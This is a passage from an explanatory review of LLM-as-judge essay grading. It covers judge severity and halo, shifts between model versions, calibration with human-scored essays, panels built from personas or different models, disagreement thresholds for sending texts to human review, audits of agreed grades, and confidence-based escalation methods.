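Comparisons like that last one exaggerate the problem. Human scores contain chance errors, so the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the rater marked too low by accident. A perfect judge would score those essays higher and so appear too generous. Sunkavalli avoided this on ASAP by sorting essays by one rater's score and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. On two of the four essay sets, every judge's scores were still compressed towards the middle. The third set showed no such pattern, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. A teacher would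 therefore need to check a judge on the essays in question before assuming that it scores weak writers too high and strong ones too low.

Leading models may be getting closer to agreeing with human raters. None of the older models in Mathew and colleagues' study had a QWK above 0.30 on ASAP, where two human raters reached 0.72 with each other. Rangel and Davalos measured 0.75 for Claude Fable 5.1 on 50 essays from ASAP 2.0, which is about the level of agreement between two human raters. With so few essays, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

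### The halo result that reversed

To measure halo, Sunkavalli removed the part of each trait score that the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the trait's difficulty could explain. Any correlation left among the traits is a sign of halo. This leftover correlation averaged 0.26 for the LLM judges on the Brazilian essays, compared with 0.15 for trained raters on two ASAP sets. The difference just exceeded the pre-registered margin of 0.10, so the LLMs appeared to show more halo than people.

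But the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages, on different traits. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same traits on the same ASAP essays as the humans, the result reversed. The median judge's figure was 0.19 on the first set of essays and 0.37 on the second, while the human raters' figures were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The human figures had risen sharply because the calculation now included the LLM judges. Sunkavalli regards the question as open, partly because the second comparison wasn't in the original plan.

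Scoring each competency in a separate call reduces halo. When six of the cheaper judges scored the five Brazilian competencies this way, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This requires five calls per essay instead of one.

### New versions of the same model

Replacing a judge with its successor can change every grade. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and severity shifted in all five by more than chance could explain:

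| Change of model | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The direction of the shift can't be predicted from the developer, or even from the previous update. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between terms would see its average fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even if the students' writing stayed the same. All the models ran on one cloud platform, so changes in how the platform served them may account for part of the shifts.

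QWK clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would shift while QWK stayed the same. Someone who tracked agreement with human scores would therefore have had some warning of these shifts.

A more direct check is to set aside 20 essays and score them with both the old and the new version. In simulations based on the audit's data, this caught each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of cases. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. The check needs no human scores because it only compares the two versions.

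### What calibration can and cannot fix

Correcting a judge's severity by adding a constant requires human scores on some essays to calculate that constant. Sunkavalli tested the correction on Brazilian essays that were not used in the calculation. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores, averaged over the judges.

| Human-scored essays used | Typical error after correction (points) |
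|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Ten essays gave most of the benefit. Fitting a straight line to 100 essays, which can stretch the scale as well as shift it, reduced the error to 154, but the test didn't show that this was better than a simple shift. A more flexible method that matched the two score distributions did worse, at 178. Most of the error remained in every case because it came from disagreement about individual essays and errors in the human scores.

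The effect on a pass mark was larger. With the mark at 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human scores. After correction with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

Kucia and colleagues calculated how many human-scored essays it takes to be confident that a judge is harsher or more lenient than human graders on average. Five were enough to detect harshness on grammar. Llama 3.1 70B's overall scores on ASAP 2.0 with the full rubric required more than 500 in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other, because the average gap was only 0.05 points, which is so small that it hardly needs correcting.

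Calibration also has less information to use when a judge gives only whole numbers. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to redraw the boundaries between the six grades for their best single model, and its QWK fell from 0.575 to 0.538. When they applied the same method to each essay's word count instead of a language model's scores, the QWK was 0.688. They advise against grading by length when the result matters to the student, but recommend word count as a baseline for measuring how much of a judge's agreement with people goes beyond length.

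## How can judges be given different priors, and do they then judge differently?

A designer can give two judges different priors by using different models or by giving the same model different instructions. Either change can move the scores a lot without making the panel more accurate. Two judges may differ in how generously they mark and still make the same mistakes on the same essays.

### Four ways to make judges differ

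| Method | Sample instruction |
|---|---|
| Models from different developers | "Score this essay from 1 to 10 using the rubric below." Both models get the same words. |
| Personas | "You are a strict examiner. Look for flaws, and give 8 or more only if you find no serious one." The other judge is told to be generous. |
| One judge per trait | "Score only the argument and its evidence. Ignore grammar, spelling and layout." |
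| Different rubrics or examples | "Here are two essays that our readers scored 4 and 8. Use them as your guide." The other judge gets a different pair. |

Using models from different developers gives the judges different priors through training. The other three methods can run on a single model, which is simpler to set up, but every judge on the panel then has that model's gaps in knowledge and perception.

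### Why a harsh judge and a lenient judge can add nothing

A different prior can make a judge grade more harshly or more leniently. It can also change what the judge comments on, such as sources instead of spelling. It can also change which essays the judge gets wrong, and only this third effect makes the judges' errors less correlated.

Suppose trained readers score six essays from 1 to 10. A designer has one model grade the same essays with a harsh persona and with a lenient one, and has a model from another developer grade them too. The last column is the root-mean-square difference between each judge's scores and the readers' scores.

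| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | |
| Harsh persona | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 1.63 |
| Lenient persona | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1.63 |
| Average of the two personas | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 1.29 |
| Other model | 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 1.63 |
| Average of harsh persona and other model | 5 | 5.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 0.91 |

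The lenient persona scores every essay two points higher than the harsh one. Their average is more accurate than either persona's scores, but adding one point to each of the harsh persona's scores gives the same numbers with half the calls. The averaged score is still two points too high for Essay 1 and two points too low for Essay 5. The gap between the personas can't show which essays need an arbiter either, because it is the same for all six, so any threshold would select all of them or none.

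The other model is as lenient as the lenient persona and has the same typical error. But it makes its errors on different essays, so some of them cancel the harsh persona's.

The general rule uses each judge's errors after correcting for severity. If these have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and a correlation of ρ, then:

variance of the average's error = (σ_A² + σ_B² + 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / 4

Adding a constant to a judge's scores changes none of the terms on the right. The two personas have a correlation of 1, so averaging them only corrects for severity. The harsh persona and the other model have a correlation of 0, and averaging them halves the variance.

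A change in what a judge comments on affects the grade only if it also changes the scores. If a judge starts criticizing weak sources in every essay and takes a point off each, its scoring has become more severe but has not otherwise changed. The comments may still be useful to the student or to an arbiter.

### Thirteen reviewers from one model

In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) gave 13 personas to a single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and had them review 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The critical persona looked for flaws, while the permissive one assumed good faith. The theorist checked whether the ideas were logically sound, the empiricist examined data and statistics, and the pedagogical persona focused on clear explanation. Every persona also received the conference's reviewer guidelines and a summary of related research.

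A meta-reviewer running on the same model then read all the reviews and a reply that another copy of the model had written for the authors. It checked the reviewers' claims against the paper, threw out unsupported ones and combined the rest into a recommendation. Accuracy here means agreement with the conference's decision to accept or reject the paper.

| Reviewer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 46.8% |
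| Critical | 53.6% |
| Empiricist | 67.6% |
| Pedagogical | 70.3% |
| Default (no particular leaning) | 70.6% |
| Theorist | 71.9% |
| Average of all personas | 64.8% |
| Majority vote of all personas | 75.1% |
| Meta-review of all personas | 81.8% |
| Average human reviewer | 83.9% |

The sample had 893 accepted papers and 1,070 rejected ones, so rejecting every paper would have been right 54.5% of the time and accepting every paper 45.5%. The critical and permissive personas were about as accurate as these baselines. Changing their severity had left them almost unable to tell good papers from bad.

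Their kappas with the other reviewers were near zero or negative, while the default persona and the majority vote showed moderate agreement, at about 0.5. A low kappa can mean that a judge isn't distinguishing between papers, rather than that it is judging independently, because a reviewer who gives every paper the same verdict has a kappa of zero with everybody. Human and LLM reviewers also agreed poorly, with kappas of about 0.1 to 0.2.

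The specialised personas did notice different things. On a paper about hiding watermarks in images, which the conference rejected, the theorist recommended rejection largely because the theory was thin, and the pedagogical persona because the ideas were hard to follow. The empiricist complained that the results came from single runs but recommended acceptance. Yet all three asked how much memory the training method needed and criticised the presentation. Two objected to stray line numbers in the text. Submissions to such conferences usually have line numbers in the margin, and the software that converted the paper to plain text probably mixed them in. All the personas read the same converted copy, so changing the persona could not have prevented that mistake.

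The majority vote beat the theorist, the best single persona in the table, by 3.2 percentage points. A vote among only the theorist, empiricist and pedagogical personas reached 71.2%, no better than the theorist alone. The pedagogical persona did much better when its prompt was shortened by leaving out the conference guidelines and the research summary. It then scored 75.5 by itself on F1, a measure that here gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, about the same as the 75.1 for the vote of all the personas.

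The meta-review was clearly better than the vote, but it also drew on fact-checking and the authors' reply. Sahu and colleagues did not compare it with a meta-review of 13 reviews from one persona, so how much the different priors contributed is unknown. The result also depended heavily on which personas were included. The meta-reviewer reached 74.8% with the three specialists' reviews, but only 61.2% when a "base" group, apparently the critical, permissive and default personas, was added.

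When the choice was among five outcomes, from an oral presentation down to rejection without review, the meta-review was right 52.5% of the time, while answering "reject" every time would have been right 50.9% of the time. The human reviewers had an advantage in the accept-or-reject comparison because their own scores had helped determine the decisions.

### One judge per trait

Assigning each judge a different aspect of the essay is a more natural way to get different priors, since human rubrics already separate argument from grammar. *MAGIC* (Jordán, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used five judges, one each for response to the question, persuasiveness, organisation, vocabulary and grammar. Each saw only its own part of the rubric. In a further call, the model acted as an orchestrator, reading the judges' scores and comments and giving the final grade. The test set was 48 GRE practice essays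 that ETS had published with scores and commentary.

| Model | QWK, single judge | QWK, five judges and orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.607 | 0.762 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.613 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.605 | 0.731 |

These gains are large, but they come from few essays and small models. An earlier version of the paper, *MAGIC* by Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025), reported a QWK of 0.680 for the single Gemma 12B judge and 0.813 for its panel, also on 48 GRE essays, so the figures depend a good deal on the set-up. In that version, the QWK for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in either version, rose only from 0.689 to 0.711.

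Part of the gain may have another explanation. In the prompts printed in the earlier version, the argument judges and the orchestrator were told that length matters and that a well-developed essay has at least three or four good paragraphs, but the single judge was not. Human essay scores often follow length closely, so this hint alone could have raised agreement with them.

In the earlier version, averaging the specialists' scores did worse than a single judge with the Llama models, with a QWK of about 0.51 against 0.59 for Llama 8B and 0.63 against 0.69 for Llama 70B, but it helped with the two Gemma models. The orchestrator beat the average every time, perhaps because it could weigh the traits unequally, as human readers may do. It also read the essay itself.

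Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, ran a larger test with a newer model, GPT-5.1, on 450 essays from ASAP 2.0. They compared a single judge, which had the full rubric, with a panel of three specialists that scored content, structure and language. A chair set the panel's final score under fixed rules. If any specialist gave a 1, the essay got a 1, and if any gave a 2, it could get no more than a 3. They ran both designs with and without 12 example essays, two for each score.

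| Design | QWK without examples | QWK with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.566 | 0.717 |
| Three specialists and chair | 0.592 | 0.745 |

The examples improved QWK by about 0.15, roughly five times as much as the specialists did. A single judge with examples easily beat the panel without them, using one call per essay instead of four.

With examples, the panel gave exactly the readers' score to 257 essays and the single judge to 243. All of that advantage came from weak essays:

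| Readers' score | Essays | Single judge correct | Panel correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 150 | 80 (53%) | 101 (67%) |
| 3–4 | 271 | 154 (57%) | 147 (54%) |
| 5–6 | 29 | 9 (31%) | 9 (31%) |

Idowu and Almasoud credit the chair's rules for the better results on weak essays, and suggest that a single judge does well on middling essays because it can balance a strength against a weakness. That is plausible, but the rules can only push scores down, so a harsher judge would produce roughly the same pattern. The breakdown shows how many of the essays that readers scored 1 were also scored 1 by each design, but not how many better essays each design wrongly scored 1. A fair test of the specialists would compare them with a single judge corrected for severity.

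*Beyond Consensus* (2025) also describes a veto that lets a minority of judges overrule the rest, to offset the judges' shared tendency to approve. The judges gave true-or-false verdicts on other models' output, and their shared bias still limited the method.

There is also evidence against splitting up a rubric. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared several grading methods on 235 school essays and three sets of non-essay texts. Breaking the rubric into smaller weighted criteria consistently did worse than giving a model the whole rubric in one call. The researchers tuned the weights on artificial examples, which may have hurt the method's performance. The method also had no orchestrator to reconsider the essay, so the result is consistent with *MAGIC*, where plain averages did poorly with the Llama models.

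### Does changing the model do more than changing the prompt?

Judges built on different models do judge short texts differently. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models the correct answers to difficult questions and had them mark other answers as correct or incorrect. On the 47 answers that divided the judges most, switching the model changed 36.5% of verdicts, and switching the amount of detail in the prompt changed 17.5%. Switching the model's reasoning effort changed 13.5%, though it had no significant effect on accuracy or severity, so noise may account for much of the prompt's apparent effect.

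More detail in the prompt mostly made the judges stricter. Accepting wrong answers fell from 81% to 52% of their errors, while their accuracy hardly changed. A designer who gives one judge a short rubric and another a long one may therefore make the second judge stricter without meaning to.

For essays, the case for using different models is less clear. The largest effect in Sunkavalli's audit was the difference in severity between models, which adds no information to a panel. A second model may also disagree with the first about particular essays, but that may only be because it grades less accurately. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) combined five models from Google and OpenAI to grade written medical answers. The panel's kappa with physicians was 0.695, compared with 0.694 for the best single model.

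Models from different developers can also share a prior. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), both a Llama judge from Meta and a Qwen judge from Alibaba marked essays down for informal or non-native phrasing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

An instruction that works for one model may not work for another. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) scored 153 psychology essays from three British universities with 27 prompts on each of three models. The prompts differed in how detailed the rubric was, the information they gave about how marks are usually distributed, and how they instructed the model to reach a score. Rubric detail explained 57% of the variation in Gemini 3 Flash's error across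 prompts but had no significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. For those two, the instructions on how to reach a score mattered more.

At one university, the best combination of model and prompt had a typical error of 5.8 marks out of 100. The worst had an error of 10.9, compared with 7.0 if every essay had simply been given the average mark. Corsi and colleagues picked the best and worst after seeing the results, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, a judge with an unusual prompt may disagree with the rest of a panel because it grades badly.

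### Pairing opposite biases

If one model is known to be harsh and another lenient, weighting them against each other should at least correct the average. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tried this on written answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five models and six clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient than the clinicians, and GPT-5 was much harsher.

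The researchers counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very probably within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge or panel | Criteria matched, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 1 |
| GPT-5 alone | 2 |
| Gemini (weight 0.65) with GPT-5 (weight 0.16) | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 alone | 4 |
| Claude (0.45), Gemini (0.38) and MedGemma (0.16) | 5 |
| All five models, equal weights | 1 |

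The opposite pair did better than either of its members but no better than Claude alone. Combining all five models without choosing weights did not help. The improvement came from the weights, and choosing them requires human scores, which could instead be used to correct a single judge's severity.

The measure also compares average scores on each criterion, so a panel could match the clinicians' average while overrating some answers and underrating others, as the average of the two personas did with the six essays. On demographic bias, nearly every model gave a perfect score to answers in which some clinicians saw bias. Because the five models' scores were almost identical, no weighting of them could recover the bias they missed.

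### Testing two priors on a labelled sample

Before using two priors, a school or exam board can measure whether they differ usefully. For this it needs two sets of essays that trained readers have already scored, preferably with at least two readers per essay.

1. Have Judge A score the first set twice and Judge B score it once.
2. Subtract the readers' score from each judge's score, then subtract that judge's average error. This removes severity.
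3. Correlate A's remaining errors with B's, and compare the result with the correlation between A's two runs.
4. On the second set, apply the severity corrections found on the first. Compare the average of A and B with the average of two calls to whichever judge did better on the first set.

The comparison with A's second run matters because the readers make mistakes too. If they scored an essay too low, both judges will appear to have scored it too high, so the judges' errors will be correlated even if the judges are otherwise independent. The same mistakes affect the comparison between A's two runs. If the errors of A and B are as strongly correlated as those of A's two runs, the new prior has probably added little more than a repeated call would.

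A lower correlation is still not enough if B is much less accurate. From the formula for the average's error, adding B improves on A alone only if:

σ_B² + 2ρσ_Aσ_B < 3σ_A²

If their errors are uncorrelated, judge B's errors can be up to 73% larger than judge A's before averaging the two becomes worse than using A alone. The limit falls to about 30% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 11% at 0.8. The fourth step tests directly whether averaging helps, using a stricter comparison: two calls to the better judge. Resampling the essays shows how much the result depends on which essays were chosen. For the German medical answers, the difference in kappa between the five-model panel and the best single judge ranged from −0.057 to +0.058 under resampling.

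## When should a gap between two scores trigger a review?

Under the basic rule, a text goes to an arbiter when |s₁ − s₂| > t, where s₁ and s₂ are the two judges' scores and t is the disagreement threshold. The aim is to find wrong grades, so the right t depends on how often grades are wrong when the gap is large and on how much a review costs. Estimating how often they are wrong requires a sample of human-scored texts.

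### Versions of the rule

With three or more judges, a system can use the range (the highest score minus the lowest), the standard deviation, or any disagreement over whether the text passes (here, the pass mark is 5 out of 10) to trigger a review. These rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same scores.

| Rule for sending a text to review | Scores 5, 6, 9 | Scores 4, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Range above 2 | Range 4: review | Range 1: accept |
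| Standard deviation above 1.5 | 1.70: review | 0.47: accept |
| Any dissent about passing | All pass: accept | One fails it: review |

A threshold chosen for two judges will trigger too many reviews when applied to the range of a larger panel (the highest score minus the lowest). If the judges' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the range averages 1.13 points for two judges, 1.69 for three and 2.33 for five. The range grows because a larger panel has more chances to include a score that is far off, even if each judge is just as accurate.

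When judges score traits separately, differences can cancel in the total. A judge who gives 3 for argument and 8 for grammar reaches the same total as one who gives 8 and 3. Applying the rule to each trait catches these differences but triggers more reviews. If each of five traits has a 10% chance of a large gap, and the chances are independent, 41% of texts will have at least one. Under the Pennsylvania rule, any disagreement on five qualities triggered a rereading, and 79% of papers went to a third scorer.

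A rule can also consider where the scores fall on the scale. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, graded chatbots' written replies to people asking for advice. To screen a new chatbot cheaply, they suggest scoring its replies with two LLM judges and having a person inspect every disagreement and every borderline case. Human scorers still decide any comparison meant for publication, because the judges were weakest on the fault the study was designed to measure, which was offering comforting words in place of useful help. On 191 of the replies, the judges' average scores for that fault agreed with those of two outside raters at a weighted kappa of only 0.49, compared with 0.79 between the two raters.

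### How well does a gap find wrong grades?

A gap rule is an error detector, so we can describe it with three numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong grades it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable grades it flags. The cost per text is the price of the judges' calls plus the price of a review multiplied by the share of texts flagged.

Suppose two judges with equal severity score 1,000 essays. Each judge's errors are normally distributed and independent of the other's, with a standard deviation of half a point on 900 essays and two points on the other 100, which are hard to grade. A gap of two points or more triggers a review, and a grade counts as wrong if the judges' average is more than a point off.

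| | Wrong grade | Acceptable grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23 | 29 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 29 | 919 | 948 |
| Total | 52 | 948 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 23/52, or 44%, and the false-alarm rate is 29/948, or 3%. Reviews account for nearly all the cost. Scoring 1,000 essays with both GLM-5.2 and Gemma-4-31B costs $2.12 at the list prices Rangel and Davalos give. If a person charges $3 per review, the 52 reviews cost $156, or about 16 cents per essay graded.

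A cheap review rule is of little use if it lets too many wrong grades through. In *From Efficiency to Sufficiency*, Gui (2026) proposes comparing essay-scoring systems by "cost per defensible score", which includes labour and time. This means considering only systems that meet the measurement requirements, then choosing the cheapest. A rule that misses 56% of wrong grades might not meet those requirements.

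The rule works in this example only because some essays are harder to grade than others. If the judges' errors e₁ and e₂ have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then:

covariance of the gap and the average's error = cov(e₁ − e₂, (e₁ + e₂)/2) = (σ₁² − σ₂²)/2

When two judges are equally accurate, the gap between their scores is uncorrelated with the error in their average. If their errors are also normally distributed, with the same spread on every essay, the gap gives no information about that error, and reviewing the essays with the largest gaps works no better than picking essays at random. For example, if one judge scores an essay a point too high and the other scores it a point too low, the gap is two points but the average is correct. If both score it two points too high, there is no gap, but the average is two points too high.

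Correlated errors weaken the rule further, because they shrink the gaps between scores and make the averages less accurate. If the two judges' errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, there would be 75 wrong grades instead of 52, and the rule would flag only 18 of them, or 24%.

LLM judges make large errors on the same essays. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the median open-weight model was off by two points or more on 9% of essays. If 18 such models erred independently, 12 of them would make errors that large on almost none of 1,000 essays, yet they did so on 36. Judges that all underrate a long, strong essay give it similar scores, so a rule based on the gap between scores usually won't trigger a review.

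### Remove severity first

If one judge is harsher than the other, the rule flags essays for that reason alone. Take two judges whose scores differ by 133 points on average, the largest shift that Sunkavalli measured between an older and a newer model. As an illustration, suppose that the difference varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 80 points, that it is normally distributed, and that the threshold is 100. With Z as a standard normal variable:

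share flagged = P(Z > (100 − 133)/80) + P(Z < (−100 − 133)/80) = 0.66

After subtracting 133 from the more lenient judge's scores:

share flagged = 2 × P(Z > 100/80) = 0.21

The uncorrected rule also picks the wrong essays. It flags an essay with a gap of 133 points, which is the usual difference between these judges. It accepts an essay that both judges score the same, even though the harsh judge has rated it 133 points higher than its usual severity would predict. The harsh judge was unusually generous on half of the essays that the corrected rule flags, and the uncorrected rule misses nearly all of those.

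You can estimate the average gap between two judges from a batch of texts that both have graded, without human scores. Correcting for it puts the judges on the same scale, but both may still be too harsh. Matching them to human graders requires human-scored essays. When Sunkavalli used such essays to correct two versions of a model, a false 133-point fall in a year group's average shrank to 0.1 points.

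Subtracting a constant from one judge's scores is not enough when the difference in severity depends on the quality of the essay. Suppose Judge A gives a weak essay 2 and a strong one 9, while Judge B, which rarely uses the ends of the scale, gives them 4 and 7. Both judges average 5.5, so there is no constant to subtract, but a threshold of 1 flags both essays. Stretching B's scores around their mean to match the standard deviation of A's removes most such gaps.

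If both judges bunch their scores in the middle of the scale, there may be no gap between them even when both are wrong. In Rangel and Davalos's study, Kimi-K2.6 scored only 0.01 points below the human raters on average, but it bunched its scores in the middle like the other models. The median model gave a 5 or 6 to just 3% of the essays that people had scored 5 or 6. Severity also varied with the assignment. The median model scored essays on driverless cars 0.25 points below the human raters and essays on car-free cities 0.12 points above them, so a correction based on one assignment may not work for another.

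Rangel and Davalos recommend using a few dozen human-scored essays to map model scores onto the human scale, then sending essays with extreme predicted scores to a person. With 100 human-scored essays, a formula combining three models' scores with essay length was off by two points or more on 3.2% of essays, compared with 6.6% for the best single model. The formula did not use a disagreement rule. They warn that using length can reward wordiness.

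### Choosing the threshold

A school can choose the threshold t using a sample of essays that trained readers and both judges have scored. Here is an invented sample of 200 essays, with scores already corrected for severity. A grade counts as wrong if the judges' average differs from the readers' score by more than a point.

| Gap between judges | Essays | Wrong grades | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
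| 0 | 70 | 4 | 6% |
| 1 | 74 | 6 | 8% |
| 2 | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| 4 or more | 6 | 4 | 67% |

Reviewing a group of essays is worthwhile if:

share wrong × share of wrong grades that the review corrects > cost of a review / cost of a wrong grade

If a review corrects every wrong grade, and a wrong grade is as bad as doing four reviews, the break-even share is 25%. The school should then review gaps of 3 or more, so t is 2. If a wrong grade is as bad as eight reviews, the break-even share falls to 12.5% and t falls to 1. If it is as bad as 20, the share is 5%, and a person should read every essay, including those on which the judges agree exactly. This may be the best policy for an exam that decides someone's future.

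If the arbiter corrects only half of the wrong grades, the break-even share doubles. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the share of grades that are wrong. Six of the 14 essays with a gap of 3 had wrong grades, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 71%. Trying several thresholds and keeping the best one exaggerates its benefit, so the school should test the chosen threshold on essays it didn't use to choose it.

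The human scores need checking too, because people often disagree about the same text. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined three benchmarks, one of them made up of summaries of computer code, and found that human raters had low consensus on 3% to 50% of the items, depending on the benchmark. Rounding can also decide whether a grade counts as wrong. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that 47% of the average human ratings fell halfway between two levels. Rounding these averages up made one judge look almost half a level too harsh, while rounding them down made it look not harsh at all. Counting a grade as wrong only when it falls clearly outside the range of scores from two or more readers avoids sending essays to review because of a rounding rule.

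### Auditing the texts on which judges agree

In the invented sample, a threshold of 2 leaves 17 of the 27 wrong grades unflagged. A school that reviewed only flagged essays would miss them. It would know how many of its flags were justified but not its hit rate, which also depends on the number of errors among essays with small gaps.

Judges can agree on a wrong grade because they share a bias. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, human raters placed the ELLIPSE essays in the top two of five levels on 36% of the criteria scored. Three LLM judges and Jev, a cheaper classifier that returns a probability for each level, each did so on at most 4%. The researchers also examined the 12 most confident errors that another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, made on these essays. The three LLM judges were wrong in the same direction on all 12.

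The grading scale can also lead judges to agree on a wrong score. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined 45 written proofs that the judges passed and human graders failed. The humans had given 32 of them a 4 or 5 out of 7, but the judges could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7. A judge that rated a proof mostly right had to round its score up to 6, which was a pass. GPT-5.5 reviewed 25 of the disputed passes without being told who had given which verdict. It agreed with the humans on 15 and with the judges on 10, so some of the human grades were debatable.

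An audit takes a random sample of the agreed texts and has a person grade them without seeing the judges' scores. If a share p of all agreed texts has the wrong grade, the chance of finding no errors among n sampled texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the school checks 60 texts and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the agreed grades are wrong. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 texts with no errors. If the school checks n texts and finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if it finds two, to about 6.3/n.

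A bound of 1% still allows 100 wrong grades among 10,000 agreed essays, and the bound for a single group of students can be much higher. If only 15 of the 300 audited essays are by students writing in a second language, and none of those has a wrong grade, the bound for that group is about 20%. An exam board worried about bias against a group needs to sample more of that group's essays.

### Trust or Escalate

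The same kind of bound can set a threshold in advance. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) do this in *Trust or Escalate* with a method they call cascaded selective evaluation. A cheap judge decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of short summaries and pairs of chatbot answers, with the judge picking the better text in each pair.

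1. **Simulate annotators.** The prompt shows the judge a few examples of preferences and asks it to predict the same annotator's verdict on a new pair. The system repeats this with up to five sets of examples, each standing for a different person, and averages the probabilities. If the five give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.74.
2. **Set a target.** The user chooses the agreement with people that accepted verdicts must reach, such as 90%, and the acceptable risk that the calibration fails to secure it, such as 10%.
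3. **Calibrate the threshold.** On several hundred human-labelled pairs, the system starts with a very high confidence threshold and counts how often the judge's accepted verdicts differ from the human ones. From that count it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds 10%.
4. **Escalate.** Pairs below the threshold go to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold, calibrated on the pairs that earlier judges passed on. If the last judge isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict.

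The bound makes the method cautious. With these targets, a single judge's threshold needs at least 22 accepted verdicts with no errors, since 0.9²² is just under 0.10. For a cascade, the method divides the 10% risk among the judges, so each judge's threshold needs more evidence.

The cascade ran from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, all now old models. On the summaries, with a target of 90%, it decided 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Jung and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a threshold that met the target on the calibration pairs but had no safety margin. With that threshold, GPT-4 decided 57.7% of pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. A school that picks the threshold that looks best on its sample also risks missing its target on other work.

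Stricter targets leave more work for people. In the conference submission of *Trust or Escalate*, the system decided 96.0% of summary pairs at a target of 70% agreement, but only 28.9% at a target of 95%. The undecided pairs seem to be harder. On a sample of chatbot answers, an average of 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority on undecided pairs, compared with 90.2% on decided ones.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration texts and the new texts come from the same source. It held up when the two sets contained answers by different chatbots, but Jung and colleagues did not test changes such as a new essay assignment or an updated judge. The guarantee applies to accepted verdicts as a whole, not to any particular text or group of students. It also covers only agreement with the human majority, so accepted verdicts may share any biases the majority has.

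In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) argue that such methods reject too many cases. Their judge compares two answers in both orders, and the system averages the two probabilities so that a preference for one position counts as uncertainty. For a 10% error target, the calibration set must contain at least ten correct accepted verdicts, plus nine more for every wrong one. That is easier to meet than 22 correct verdicts with no errors, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so any particular set can miss the target. On three benchmarks of chatbot answers, the actual error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

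Neither method has been shown to work on essay grades. In principle, the calibration in *Trust or Escalate* would work with a panel if the gap between judges replaced one judge's confidence, and a grade counted as correct when it fell within a point of the readers' score. But with whole-number scores, there would be only a few thresholds to choose from.

### Is one judge's confidence as good as a second judge?

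Asking a single judge for its confidence takes less compute than getting a second opinion, but an LLM's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the rolls of 500 biased dice from written descriptions. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the bias, and 15 when it had detailed descriptions and its predictions were almost perfect.

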